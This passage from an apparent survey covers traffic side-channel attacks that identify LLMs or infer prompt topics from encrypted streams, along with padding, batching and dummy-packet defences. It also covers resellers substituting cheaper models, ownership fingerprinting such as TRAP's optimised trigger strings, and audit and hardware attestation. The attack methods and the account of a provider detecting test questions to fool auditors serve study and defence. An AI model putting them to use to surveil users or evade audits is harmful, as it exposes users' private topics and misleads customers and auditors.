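4. The server sends the encrypted message without waiting for the next token.

As *Whisper Leak* explains, the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from the company's own AI service, where an answer about Portugal included a 95-byte packet for "Port" and a 93-byte packet for "ug". An eavesdropper who subtracts 91 bytes from each packet's size gets the length of every token.

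Those lengths depend partly on the model's tokenizer. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study that reconstructs conversations from encrypted traffic, found that DeepSeek splits "severability" into pieces of five and seven letters, while OpenAI's GPT splits it into pieces of two, three and seven.

Services also differ in how they group tokens into packets. DeepSeek's API mostly sent one, two or three tokens per packet, which is consistent with a model that can predict several tokens at once. OpenAI's API put exactly two tokens into 98% of its packets. An eavesdropper who knew these patterns could probably tell the two APIs apart just by counting the tokens in each packet.

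### Bursts in the traffic benchmark

The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues is the most direct evidence that packet patterns identify models. It contains 60,000 interactions with ten models, and a classifier told these models apart with 97.7% balanced accuracy. In a separate test, increasing the number of candidate models from five to twenty reduced accuracy only from 98.5% to 92.2%.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers sorted their 168 statistics into six families. For each family, they trained one classifier on that family alone and another on all the other features, then tested both on prompts not used in training. For this comparison they used one recording per model and prompt. A classifier trained on all the features scored 95.7%.

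| Feature family | Accuracy with this family alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Sending rate | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Burst statistics alone identify the model almost as well as all 168 features together, because they describe the size in bytes and duration of each run of packets, and the pause before the next. Without them, the other features still identify the model 86.3% of the time. A defence that hides only one kind of feature therefore leaves the observer many others to use.

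Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated how much information the traffic carries, regardless of the classifier used. The number of bytes in each burst of the response supplied 3.02 of the possible 3.32 bits. Fano's inequality implies that an observer who uses only these byte counts must be wrong at least about 3% of the time. A classifier that used only them was right 86.9% of the time. The gaps between packets supplied 1.68 bits, and a classifier that used only the gaps was right 59.4% of the time.

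Much of this information may have little to do with how the models write. The smallest burst in a response was almost always the same size for a given model, and it took eight different values across the ten models, so this size alone comes close to identifying the model. Pouryousef and colleagues suspect that it reflects records added by the serving system, such as metadata or a message that ends the stream. It may depend on the length of the model's name, which many APIs repeat in every message, but they did not test this. If that is the cause, an operator could remove a strong clue with almost no overhead by giving every model a name of the same length.

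The models' behaviour probably matters too. Two of the ten were versions of Qwen3-14B, one of them further trained for scientific reasoning, and the classifier recognised them 100% and 96.7% of the time. Further training changes what a model writes, which changes the size and number of its packets.

### Reworded prompts and changed temperatures

Pouryousef and colleagues tested two countermeasures that require no changes to the network. In one, they added instructions before and after the user's prompt, which changed the traffic that the answers produced and reduced fingerprinting accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. In the other, they changed the model's temperature, and accuracy fell to 75.0% at 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

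They do not report retraining the classifier on the altered traffic, and they describe both methods as weakening fingerprints "learned under a fixed configuration". An observer who retrained the classifier on answers to reworded prompts, or on answers generated at several temperatures, would probably regain much of the lost accuracy. The temperature results support this. Accuracy was lowest at the lowest of the three temperatures, whereas it should have fallen steadily as the temperature rose if randomness itself hid the model. The classifier may have done worse because the answers were unlike those it had learned from.

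Both countermeasures also change the text the user reads to confuse an eavesdropper who can't read it, whereas padding, batching and dummy packets leave the text unchanged. Pouryousef and colleagues proposed all three but did not test them, so the evidence on these methods comes mainly from studies of what users ask.

### Random padding

Cloudflare introduced random padding in March 2024, after researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed how to reconstruct a chatbot's answers from the lengths of its tokens. Under ideal conditions, their method reconstructed 29% of answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Cloudflare added a field called "p", containing a string of random length, to each streamed message. In its published example, the word "a" came with 29 characters of padding and "southern" with two, so the shorter word produced the longer message. Customers did not have to change their software.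 Cloudflare also added the padding to AI Gateway, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models.

The larger providers followed after *Whisper Leak* was disclosed to them in June 2025. OpenAI deployed a fix in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. According to *Whisper Leak*, OpenAI's fix puts random text of variable length into a field called "obfuscation", Microsoft's Azure cloud service copied it, and Mistral uses a field called "p". OpenAI includes the padding by default but lets customers switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network. Anyone querying the model can see these fields, so a company that resells a model should rename or remove them before passing the stream on, and add its own padding.

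*SkillWatermark* (2026), a later study of traffic from AI agents, describes the original token-length attack as ineffective against providers that now pad and batch. But that attack had to recover the length of each token, while identifying a model may require only the average length.

Suppose the fixed part of each message is 6 bytes longer for model B than for model A, and token lengths vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 bytes. By the sample-size formula, an eavesdropper needs three messages to tell A from B. If the service adds between 0 and 48 random bytes to each message, the standard deviation rises to about 14 bytes and the eavesdropper needs about 90 messages. A 500-token answer, sent one token per message, contains more than five times that many. Padding every message to the same length would remove the difference in length.

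### Batching

A service that batches tokens waits until it has several, say five, and sends them together. An eavesdropper then sees only the combined length of each batch, and a fifth as many gaps between packets. If the model generates a token every 30 ms, new text appears every 150 ms and the first token in each batch waits 120 ms for the other four, which most readers would hardly notice.

Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens when *Whisper Leak* collected its data, probably to send fewer messages rather than to hide anything.

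The rule for sending a batch determines whether the model's speed shows in the timing of packets or in their size. If the server sends every five tokens, packets from a model that takes 30 ms per token are 150 ms apart, and packets from one that takes 33 ms are 165 ms apart. If the server instead sends whatever is ready every 200 ms, the gaps are equal, but the faster model's packets average 6.7 tokens and the slower model's 6.1. Yan and Zhang avoided a similar problem by delaying the whole stream instead of only its first token.

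The server could hide the speed from both measurements by sending exactly five tokens every 200 ms, a rate both models can sustain, and padding each message to a common size.

### Dummy packets

The server inserts dummy packets, which contain no text, among the real ones, and the user's software discards them. Encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading the packets to find the dummies. The server can send real tokens as soon as they are ready.

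*Whisper Leak* simulated adding dummy packets to recorded traffic. The intervals between dummies followed a normal distribution centred on half the average gap between real packets, and their sizes resembled those of real packets. Total traffic typically grew to two or three times its original volume.

Dummy packets only add traffic, so they can make a slow model's stream look busier, but making a fast model's stream look slower requires delaying real tokens. The real packets keep their original times and sizes, so a classifier may still find their pattern among the dummies.

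### How well the three methods hid a topic

*Whisper Leak* tested all three methods against an eavesdropper who wanted to know whether a user was asking about the legality of money laundering. The researchers trained classifiers to separate 100 versions of that question from 11,716 unrelated ones. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 100% is perfect and roughly 50% is no better than guessing.

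| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding, as deployed by Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens, simulated | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets, simulated | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The reductions were between 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points. The classifiers seem to have been trained on defended traffic, which makes this a harder test than the one Pouryousef and colleagues used for their countermeasures.

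The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini for this summary because it was highly exposed and the defences helped it unusually little. Other models benefited more. When the classifier used only packet sizes, dummy packets lowered its score from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 Mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek R1. Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. But some services that already batched tokens were still vulnerable. The best classifier scored 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent almost 18 tokens at a time, and 99% on Alibaba's two Qwen2.5 models, which sent about four.

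Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, even though a score of 92.9% sounds high. This is probably because sensitive topics are rare. When they are, a few percentage points can decide whether mass surveillance is workable. The researchers projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For the OpenAI-hosted version of GPT-4o-mini, where the best undefended score was 98.6%, an eavesdropper could find half of those conversations with no false alarms. For the Microsoft-hosted version, where it was 93.4%, finding even a tenth of them would produce about 42 false alarms for each correct one.

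This reassurance does not apply to identifying the model. An observer may have only ten or twenty plausible candidates, so they are not looking for a rare case among thousands. The model also usually stays the same between conversations, which lets the observer combine recordings. If a defence reduced accuracy to 50% per recording among ten models, taking the most common guess across nine recordings would still be right about 90% of the time, provided the mistakes were independent and evenly spread across the other models.

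### Fixed padding compared with random padding

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of padding directly in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. They studied speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Correct guesses are sent together in a large packet, while a wrong guess produces a packet with a single token. The sequence of large and small packets depends on the text, and they used it to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked, a task where random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

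Padding each token to the same length isn't enough, because a packet with three tokens is still three times as long as a packet with one. In tests with this padding at a low temperature, a classifier still identified the question 40% to 50% of the time with one speculative decoding method, LADE, and about 80% of the time with another, BiLD.

The service therefore has to pad the whole packet. Wei and colleagues compared padding each packet to a fixed size of 1,024 bytes with adding a random number of bytes up to a limit.

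| Speculation method | No padding | Up to 12 random bytes | Up to 48 random bytes | Fixed at 1,024 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65.6% | 13.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 11.6% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| REST | 100% | 75.6% | 27.2% | 2.0% |
| Size of the text payload | 1 | 2 to 2.8 times | 5.1 to 8.2 times | About 230 times |

Random padding protected LADE and BiLD almost as well as fixed padding, with a small fraction of the extra data. It did much worse for REST, whose packet pattern hardly changes when the same question is repeated. In a second set of questions, which all asked for the symptoms of an illness, fingerprinting accuracy against REST was still 34.4% with up to 48 bytes of random padding. Fixed padding kept accuracy between 2% and 4% in every test.

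Batching had a similar weakness. When Wei and colleagues combined the output of 20 decoding steps, accuracy fell to about 10% for LADE and BiLD but only to 52% for REST.

The figure of 230 times overstates how much data fixed padding would add in practice. Wei and colleagues counted only the bytes of text, because the size of the surrounding fields varies between systems. Zhang and colleagues found that these fields add about 264 bytes to each group of tokens in DeepSeek's API. If a token averages 4.5 bytes, a one-token message is about 269 bytes. Padding the text to 1,024 bytes makes the message almost five times as long, while adding up to 48 random bytes makes it only about 9% longer on average. With fixed padding, a 500-token answer grows from about 134 to 644 kilobytes, which is still smaller than many photographs.

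Combining fixed padding with batching can send less data than an undefended stream. If the server puts five tokens into each message with a single set of fields and pads the message to 512 bytes, a 500-token answer needs 100 messages and 51 kilobytes. The undefended stream needs 134 kilobytes because it sends 400 more sets of fields. If five tokens are too long for one message, the server can move the excess to the next.

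*Whisper Leak* and Wei and colleagues both tried to identify prompts, so their percentages do not predict how well the same defences would hide a model. The difference between fixed and random padding matters in both cases. If every packet has the same size, packet sizes carry no information about the prompt or the model. The success of random padding depends on how strong and how repeatable the underlying pattern is, and a fixed difference in every message, such as a longer model name, is very repeatable.

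### Padding that does not reach the user

An application can expose its users even if its model supplier pads the stream. The application often receives text from the model's API, unpacks it and sends it on through its own connection. If it sends one token at a time without padding, an eavesdropper near the user can see the original token lengths.

Zhang and colleagues measured this by testing whether a classifier could recognise one of ten topics from encrypted traffic. On GPT-4o's API, which sent about two tokens per packet, the classifier was right 73.0% of the time for medical conversations and 80.7% for legal ones. They then built a chatbot on a GPT model with Next.js, a popular web framework. The chatbot sent each token separately, and accuracy rose to 92.0% for medical conversations and 89.2% for legal ones.

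The company that most wants to hide its model often runs such an application itself, so it has to apply the defence to its own connection with the user. The researchers found that common frameworks, including Next.js, did not support padding. They judged only one of seven typical kinds of deployment fully defended: the chatbots run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These chatbots both batch and pad, so an eavesdropper sees only a few packets of several thousand bytes each. The researchers did not test whether those packets still reveal the model.

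### What website fingerprinting adds

Researchers who identify websites from encrypted traffic have tested similar defences for much longer, often against observers who retrain. *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses* (Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues, 2026) tried to make retraining harder by generating a new defence for every connection. A program creates random rules for when to send dummy packets and, in one version, when to hold back real ones, and keeps those within set limits on extra data and delay. Each connection gets its own combination of rules, so the observer cannot train on the exact defence in use.

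The researchers simulated these and older defences on traffic from 95 websites and tested five classifiers. They first trained the classifiers for a standard time, then repeated the test, training until accuracy stopped improving and generating a new defence each time a classifier processed a recording. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier in each case.

| Defence | Standard training | Longer training | Extra data | Extra time |
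|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 97.1% | 0% | 0% |
| FRONT, random dummy packets | 90.8% | 96.3% | 73% | 0% |
| New rules per connection, dummy packets only | 75.2% | 93.5% | 59% | 0% |
| New rules per connection, dummy packets and delays | 26.0% | 78.3% | 98% | 68% |
| Tamaraw, constant sending rate | 32.5% | 44.8% | 129% | 73% |

When the observer trained for longer, dummy packets without delays gave almost no protection, even when the rules were new each time, because the observer had learned what such rules tend to do. Similarly, the retrained classifiers of Worae and colleagues worked on new draws of the same random defence. Adding delays helped considerably. Sending at a constant rate, which standardises the traffic, worked best and used the most data.

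Dummy packets can also cause delay. When Pulls and colleagues limited the capacity of the simulated network, real packets had to queue behind the dummies, and websites took 44% longer to load with the version that adds only dummies.

Defences fitted to particular traffic can also fail when the traffic changes. RegulaTor shapes traffic into patterns tuned to one collection of websites. On that collection, the best classifier reached 66% against it after standard training. On a second collection, without new tuning, the best classifier reached 94%. Against Tamaraw, the corresponding figures were 33% and 38%. The second collection was easier to classify, but that can't explain most of RegulaTor's decline, since Tamaraw was tested on the same websites and declined much less. An AI provider that tuned its padding to its current models might have to repeat the work with every release.

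Tamaraw's remaining weakness is that its packets, though regular, stop at a time that depends on the website. A service that streams tokens at a fixed pace has the same problem, because an eavesdropper can tell a 12-second answer from a 20-second one. The service could keep sending dummy packets until the next multiple of 20 seconds, so that both answers appear equally long. The user would not have to wait, because their software can detect when the real text ends. Padding the 12-second answer this way would take two-thirds more data.

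Constant-rate streaming should add less overhead for a chatbot than for a website, because a chatbot sends only a few words at a time. A website sends a large amount of data as fast as the connection allows, so a fixed rate either slows it down or wastes capacity. For a chatbot, messages of 512 bytes every 200 ms amount to about 2.6 kilobytes per second, which even a poor mobile connection can carry.

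Users can also add protection by using a VPN. The VPN provider Mullvad has offered the per-connection defences for about a year to thousands of daily users, and also pads every packet in the tunnel to the maximum size. These measures disguise traffic only between the user and the VPN server, so anyone watching the connection between the VPN server and the AI service still sees the packet sizes the service sends.

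## What customers and auditors lose when a service hides its identity

Padding responses and sending them at a fixed pace hides a model from an eavesdropper without changing the answer a customer reads. Defences against people who query the service also affect customers, because the service can't tell a customer checking a purchase from an attacker choosing a target. Both send questions and compare the answers with those of known models, so a rewording filter that cuts LLMmap's accuracy to 24% for the attacker also does so for the customer.

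Customers who pay for a particular model want to know that they are getting it. Model developers want to find services that break their licences, and researchers want to repeat experiments on the same model. Randomisation can mislead all of them by hiding a cheaper substitute or by making an honest service look dishonest, since reworded or randomly routed answers no longer match those of the official model.

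### How often resellers deliver something else

Most of the evidence concerns companies that resell access to other developers' models. Lin and colleagues first asked 24 models, through their developers' own APIs, 55 questions covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, events between 2021 and 2025, and geographical puzzles. Each model had to list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. The researchers trained a classifier for each model on features of these answers such as correctness, number of steps and length, and the classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.97. They then put the questions to ten commercial gateways, five times each, and counted how many answers the classifier attributed to the advertised model.

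| Advertised model | Official API | Lowest gateway | Highest gateway | Gateways offering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 47% | 95% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 13% | 97% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 55% | 96% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 58% | 97% | 6 |

A gateway could be reliable for one model and not for another. The gateway that scored lowest for Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 90% for both OpenAI models. A low score doesn't show what share of requests went to a different model, because a hidden instruction or a changed setting can also alter an answer's features.

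In the 25-turn conversations, GPT-4o's official API returned a single system fingerprint, while eight of the ten gateways returned two or more. The official API also passed the last two memory checks in all five runs. One gateway passed one of these checks in only one run and the other in two, perhaps because it used a weaker model or dropped the early part of the conversation to save tokens.

Cached tokens made up almost half of the input on GPT-4o's official API, but seven gateways reported none, so their customers would have missed the usual discount. Two gateways charged more than their published prices implied, one by 7.6% and the other by 62.8%.

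A more recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems with newer models. It tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, it used 25 questions that the official version answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong, and asked each one five times. The answers differed measurably from the official ones at seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so a higher price is at best weak evidence of a faithful service. The model that the worst reseller sold as Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the official API.

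The results also changed quickly. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, five were no longer suspicious and two others had become suspicious. One reseller that charged the official price had matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but was 25 percentage points behind in the second. Some of its answers described the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature as still to come, while others to the same question were correct. This suggests some requests were reaching an older model.

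For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens and three resellers counted about 4,400. One of the resellers let customers see their account balance, which showed that it charged for the extra tokens. The extra tokens may have come from a long hidden system prompt or a false count, and a customer can't tell which. If the service reports its token counts, though, the customer can at least detect the surplus by comparing them with the official API's.

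### Damage to research and safety testing

Many researchers use resellers because official APIs are expensive or unavailable in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They tested eight models at each of three resellers, and the fingerprinting tool LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 to a model other than the advertised one. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

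Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the advertised one. A dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply one, so some of these mismatches may be LLMmap errors or unannounced upgrades. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time.

A correct match did not guarantee a good service either. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through each reseller, compared with 84% through Google's API. The resellers may have changed the model's settings or instructions, but the test can't show the cause. A customer who cares about quality therefore has to test quality as well as identity.

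Safety tests were unreliable for the same reason. With one jailbreak, answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who used a reseller would have reported the model as safer than it was.

None of these audits used a random sample, so their percentages don't describe AI services in general. Differences also appear where a marketplace names its hosts. *One Token Is Enough* compared the one-word fingerprints of hosts offering the same model on OpenRouter, and in 10 of 34 comparisons they differed as much as the fingerprints of different models can.

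### Licence checks, from TRAP onwards

Developers also have reasons to identify the model behind someone else's service, such as enforcing a licence or detecting use of a leaked model. Meta's licence for Llama 2 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. In January 2024 an anonymous user published an internal Mistral model, and the company's chief executive then confirmed the leak.

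Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, designed an early check for an owner who has the weights of a model but can only chat with the suspected copy. It works as follows:

1. The owner writes a request for a random number and secretly chooses the answer, such as 314.
2. A program adds a string of meaningless text to the request and changes it piece by piece, over 1,500 steps, until the owner's model reliably answers 314. It avoids digits and 445 words related to numbers, which might give the answer away to other models.
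3. The owner sends the finished request to the suspected service. Another model will usually give some other number.

When the chosen number had four digits, three models with about 7 billion parameters gave it between 95% and 100% of the time. Other models gave it at most 0.2% of the time, and larger models from the same families as the three never did. The method still worked at least 81% of the time at temperatures below 1, but some system prompts made it much less reliable. Gubri and colleagues also warned that a filter could detect and block the meaningless text.

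Using a real random number generator, which defends against one-word fingerprints, would also defeat TRAP, because the service would return the chosen four-digit number only once in 10,000 attempts on average.

TRAP was built to recognise one exact model, so it often misses copies that somebody has trained further. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with multiple-choice questions. The owner searches for added text that makes the protected model switch to an answer it would normally reject. Models derived from it tend to make the same switch, while independent models mostly don't. The method averaged 0.986 at separating derived from independent models, compared with 0.793 for TRAP, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

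*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second successor to TRAP, which works on reasoning models, where TRAP's search for a suitable text fails. The owner collects the suspect's answers to ordinary questions, then uses their own model and several unrelated ones to calculate how likely each model would have been to write every token. A neural network compares the patterns. With false alarms held to 3%, this method found between 89% and 93% of the disguised or modified versions of three reasoning models. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, it found 54%, while TRAP found 74%.

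The two newer methods would probably fail against different defences. A filter that rewords the model's answers replaces the tokens whose probabilities the second method measures, but it can't reword the single-letter answers to the first method's multiple-choice questions. Rephrasing each question before it reaches the model would probably ruin the carefully tuned text in those multiple-choice questions, but the model would still write the answers that the second method measures.

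### How strong each side's case is

Providers can point to real attacks, such as one described by Cai and colleagues in which researchers reconstructed a model's complete output probabilities through a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Several large providers then removed or restricted the setting. But output probabilities are also the strongest software-based evidence of a model's identity, so a measure against theft can weaken an auditor's best test.

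Providers also want to replace models without asking every customer, and to hide their suppliers and engineering methods from competitors. Sometimes providers have to move requests to a less busy model. Customers object that if the model may have changed without notice, they can't repeat a result, rely on an earlier safety test or judge whether the price is fair.

How much customers lose depends largely on what the provider has promised. If a company advertises GPT-6 Astra, the model's name is already public. Disguising the answers can still protect details of its serving system, but it would also hide a switch to a different model. A shop that offers "an assistant" has promised no particular model, so its customers lose less if they can't identify it. But a hospital that had tested such an assistant would still need to know when the model behind it changed.

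The security argument is also weaker if concealment is easy to defeat. AdaptPrint, for instance, can fingerprint a service for about four cents. A disguise that stops customers who run simple tests, but not a determined attacker, adds little security while keeping most of the drawbacks of secrecy.

The law also distinguishes silence from a false statement. Consumer law in the United States and the European Union forbids misleading claims about a product, which should cover selling one model under another's name, but it doesn't generally require a company to name its suppliers. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on those models, and to regulators on request. Article 50 entitles people to know that they are dealing with an AI, but not which model it is.

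### Fixed versions and labels without names

A researcher repeating an experiment needs the same model but not necessarily its name. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a dated version of a GPT-5 chat model. The user explained that researchers didn't need to know what was in it and only needed its behaviour to stay the same after they published their results.

Keeping a version fixed in this way is called pinning. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind each identifier will not change while the identifier exists. The promise excludes aliases, the short names that Anthropic accepts for some earlier models. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved these aliases to a new version within a week of its release. OpenAI also offers both fixed identifiers and aliases. According to its *Changelog*, the alias "gpt-5.6" points to GPT-5.6 Sol.

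Providers eventually retire pinned versions. OpenAI plans to shut down the 13 November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months later. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat an experiment on it.

A service that hides its model could pin versions under neutral labels, such as "version 7". OpenAI's system fingerprint similarly shows that something has changed without showing what. It covers infrastructure and other settings as well as model weights (OpenAI, 2023), so a change doesn't prove that the provider has replaced the model. An honest gateway that divided its requests between two data centres might also return several fingerprints. Microsoft warns its Azure customers that an unchanged fingerprint doesn't guarantee identical answers either.

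Neutral labels add little expense beyond that of keeping old versions running, but they reveal the dates of model changes. Their main weakness is that customers have to trust the provider to change the label whenever it changes the model.

### Telling customers but not strangers

A service can go further and give the model's real name to selected customers:

1. The customer signs a contract that includes a duty of confidentiality, and receives an account key.
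2. The service recognises the key and adds the exact model version to each reply. Everyone else sees a neutral name.
3. If the customer also wants to test the claim, the service switches off rewording and random routing for that account.

Without the third step, customers have only the provider's word for the name. That step also creates most of the risk, since an attacker with an undisguised account could fingerprint the model as easily as if the service had no defence. The arrangement therefore suits a few large customers with contracts better than a service where anyone can open an account. A single leak would reveal the name to everyone. Even a test on an undisguised account does not show what other customers receive.

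The provider can make its statements harder to deny by signing them cryptographically. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that link a request to its output, which a customer could keep as evidence for a dispute. But *FlashProve-Next* (2026) argues that such a record comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

Signatures are more useful against a dishonest reseller. If OpenAI signed its answers, a reseller could not pass off another model's answer as GPT-6 Astra's without forging the signature. But the signature would reveal the supplier to anyone who saw it, so a company that wanted to hide its supplier would have to remove it. Wu and colleagues add that a signed answer doesn't prove that the bill is correct. They want records that also cover the customer's tool permissions, anything the reseller added to the prompt, and each category of tokens charged.

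### Confidential disclosure to an auditor

An independent auditor could check the model without telling customers what it is. The provider would show the auditor which model versions it had run and when, along with its routing rules and logs. The auditor would compare the model's answers, before any rewording, with those of a reference copy. The auditor would also send ordinary requests through accounts that the provider couldn't link to the audit, and check that they appeared in the logs as expected. The auditor could then publish a report confirming that the service matched its description, without naming the model.

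Noise added to the final answers need not hinder this auditor, who can examine the system directly. Customers have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and the provider has to trust the auditor with its secrets. The cost includes the auditor's fees and the provider's staff time, and rises with each repeated audit.

An audit can't show what happened to every request. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by sending varied questions from accounts that can't be linked to them. Logs may not reveal the substitution either, because they can be incomplete or false. Audit results also go out of date quickly if the provider can change models at will, as the two rounds of tests by Wu and colleagues illustrate.

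### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a chip sign a statement of what software it is running, so customers don't have to rely only on what the provider tells them. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter.

1. The provider loads the model and the program that runs it into the protected area.
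2. The chip computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software or weights that it covers.
3. The customer's program sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the hash together with this number, which stops the provider from replaying an old statement.
4. The customer's program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with the expected one. It then sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

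Protection slows the service modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single GPU with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total tokens per second by 3% and increased the time to the first token from 68 to 79 ms. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for most requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. A separate hardware signature for each answer would increase the overhead, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) combines the hashes of many results so that one signature covers them all.

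Attestation moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* points out that the customer has to rely on the maker's secret keys, the chip's built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. Attestation also works only on certain chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

To check the hash, the customer needs a known one to compare it with. Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open model from its published weights. That makes verification easy, but an ordinary hash would therefore identify the model to everyone who saw it. For a closed model, the developer or an auditor has to confirm which hash is genuine.

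A provider could avoid naming an open model by mixing a secret random number into the hash. This creates a commitment, which fixes the model in advance without revealing it. Customers could verify that the same model was still running, and an auditor who received the secret number could confirm which model it was. The service could then randomise its answers and the model would stay verifiable, because the proof wouldn't depend on how the answers looked. The rewording program would also have to run inside the protected area, or the chip would certify the original answer instead of the one the customer received.

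Attesting a gateway proves less than attesting the model itself. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway that proves which software handled a request before passing it to a provider's API. Checking the proof and setting up the encrypted session each took less than 5 ms in 95% of cases, while the model's first response took more than a second. The customer can confirm that the gateway forwarded the request faithfully, but must still trust the provider about which model answered it.

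Cryptographic proofs of the calculation itself would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they require far more computation. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient known system takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt. That system also proves a slightly different calculation that uses whole numbers, so an honest provider may be unable to produce a proof when rounding changes a token.

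Attestation is practical today. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, combines it with published copies of the software. But customers can't add attestation themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered it to customers who call a model through their APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such service. The paper estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attestation.
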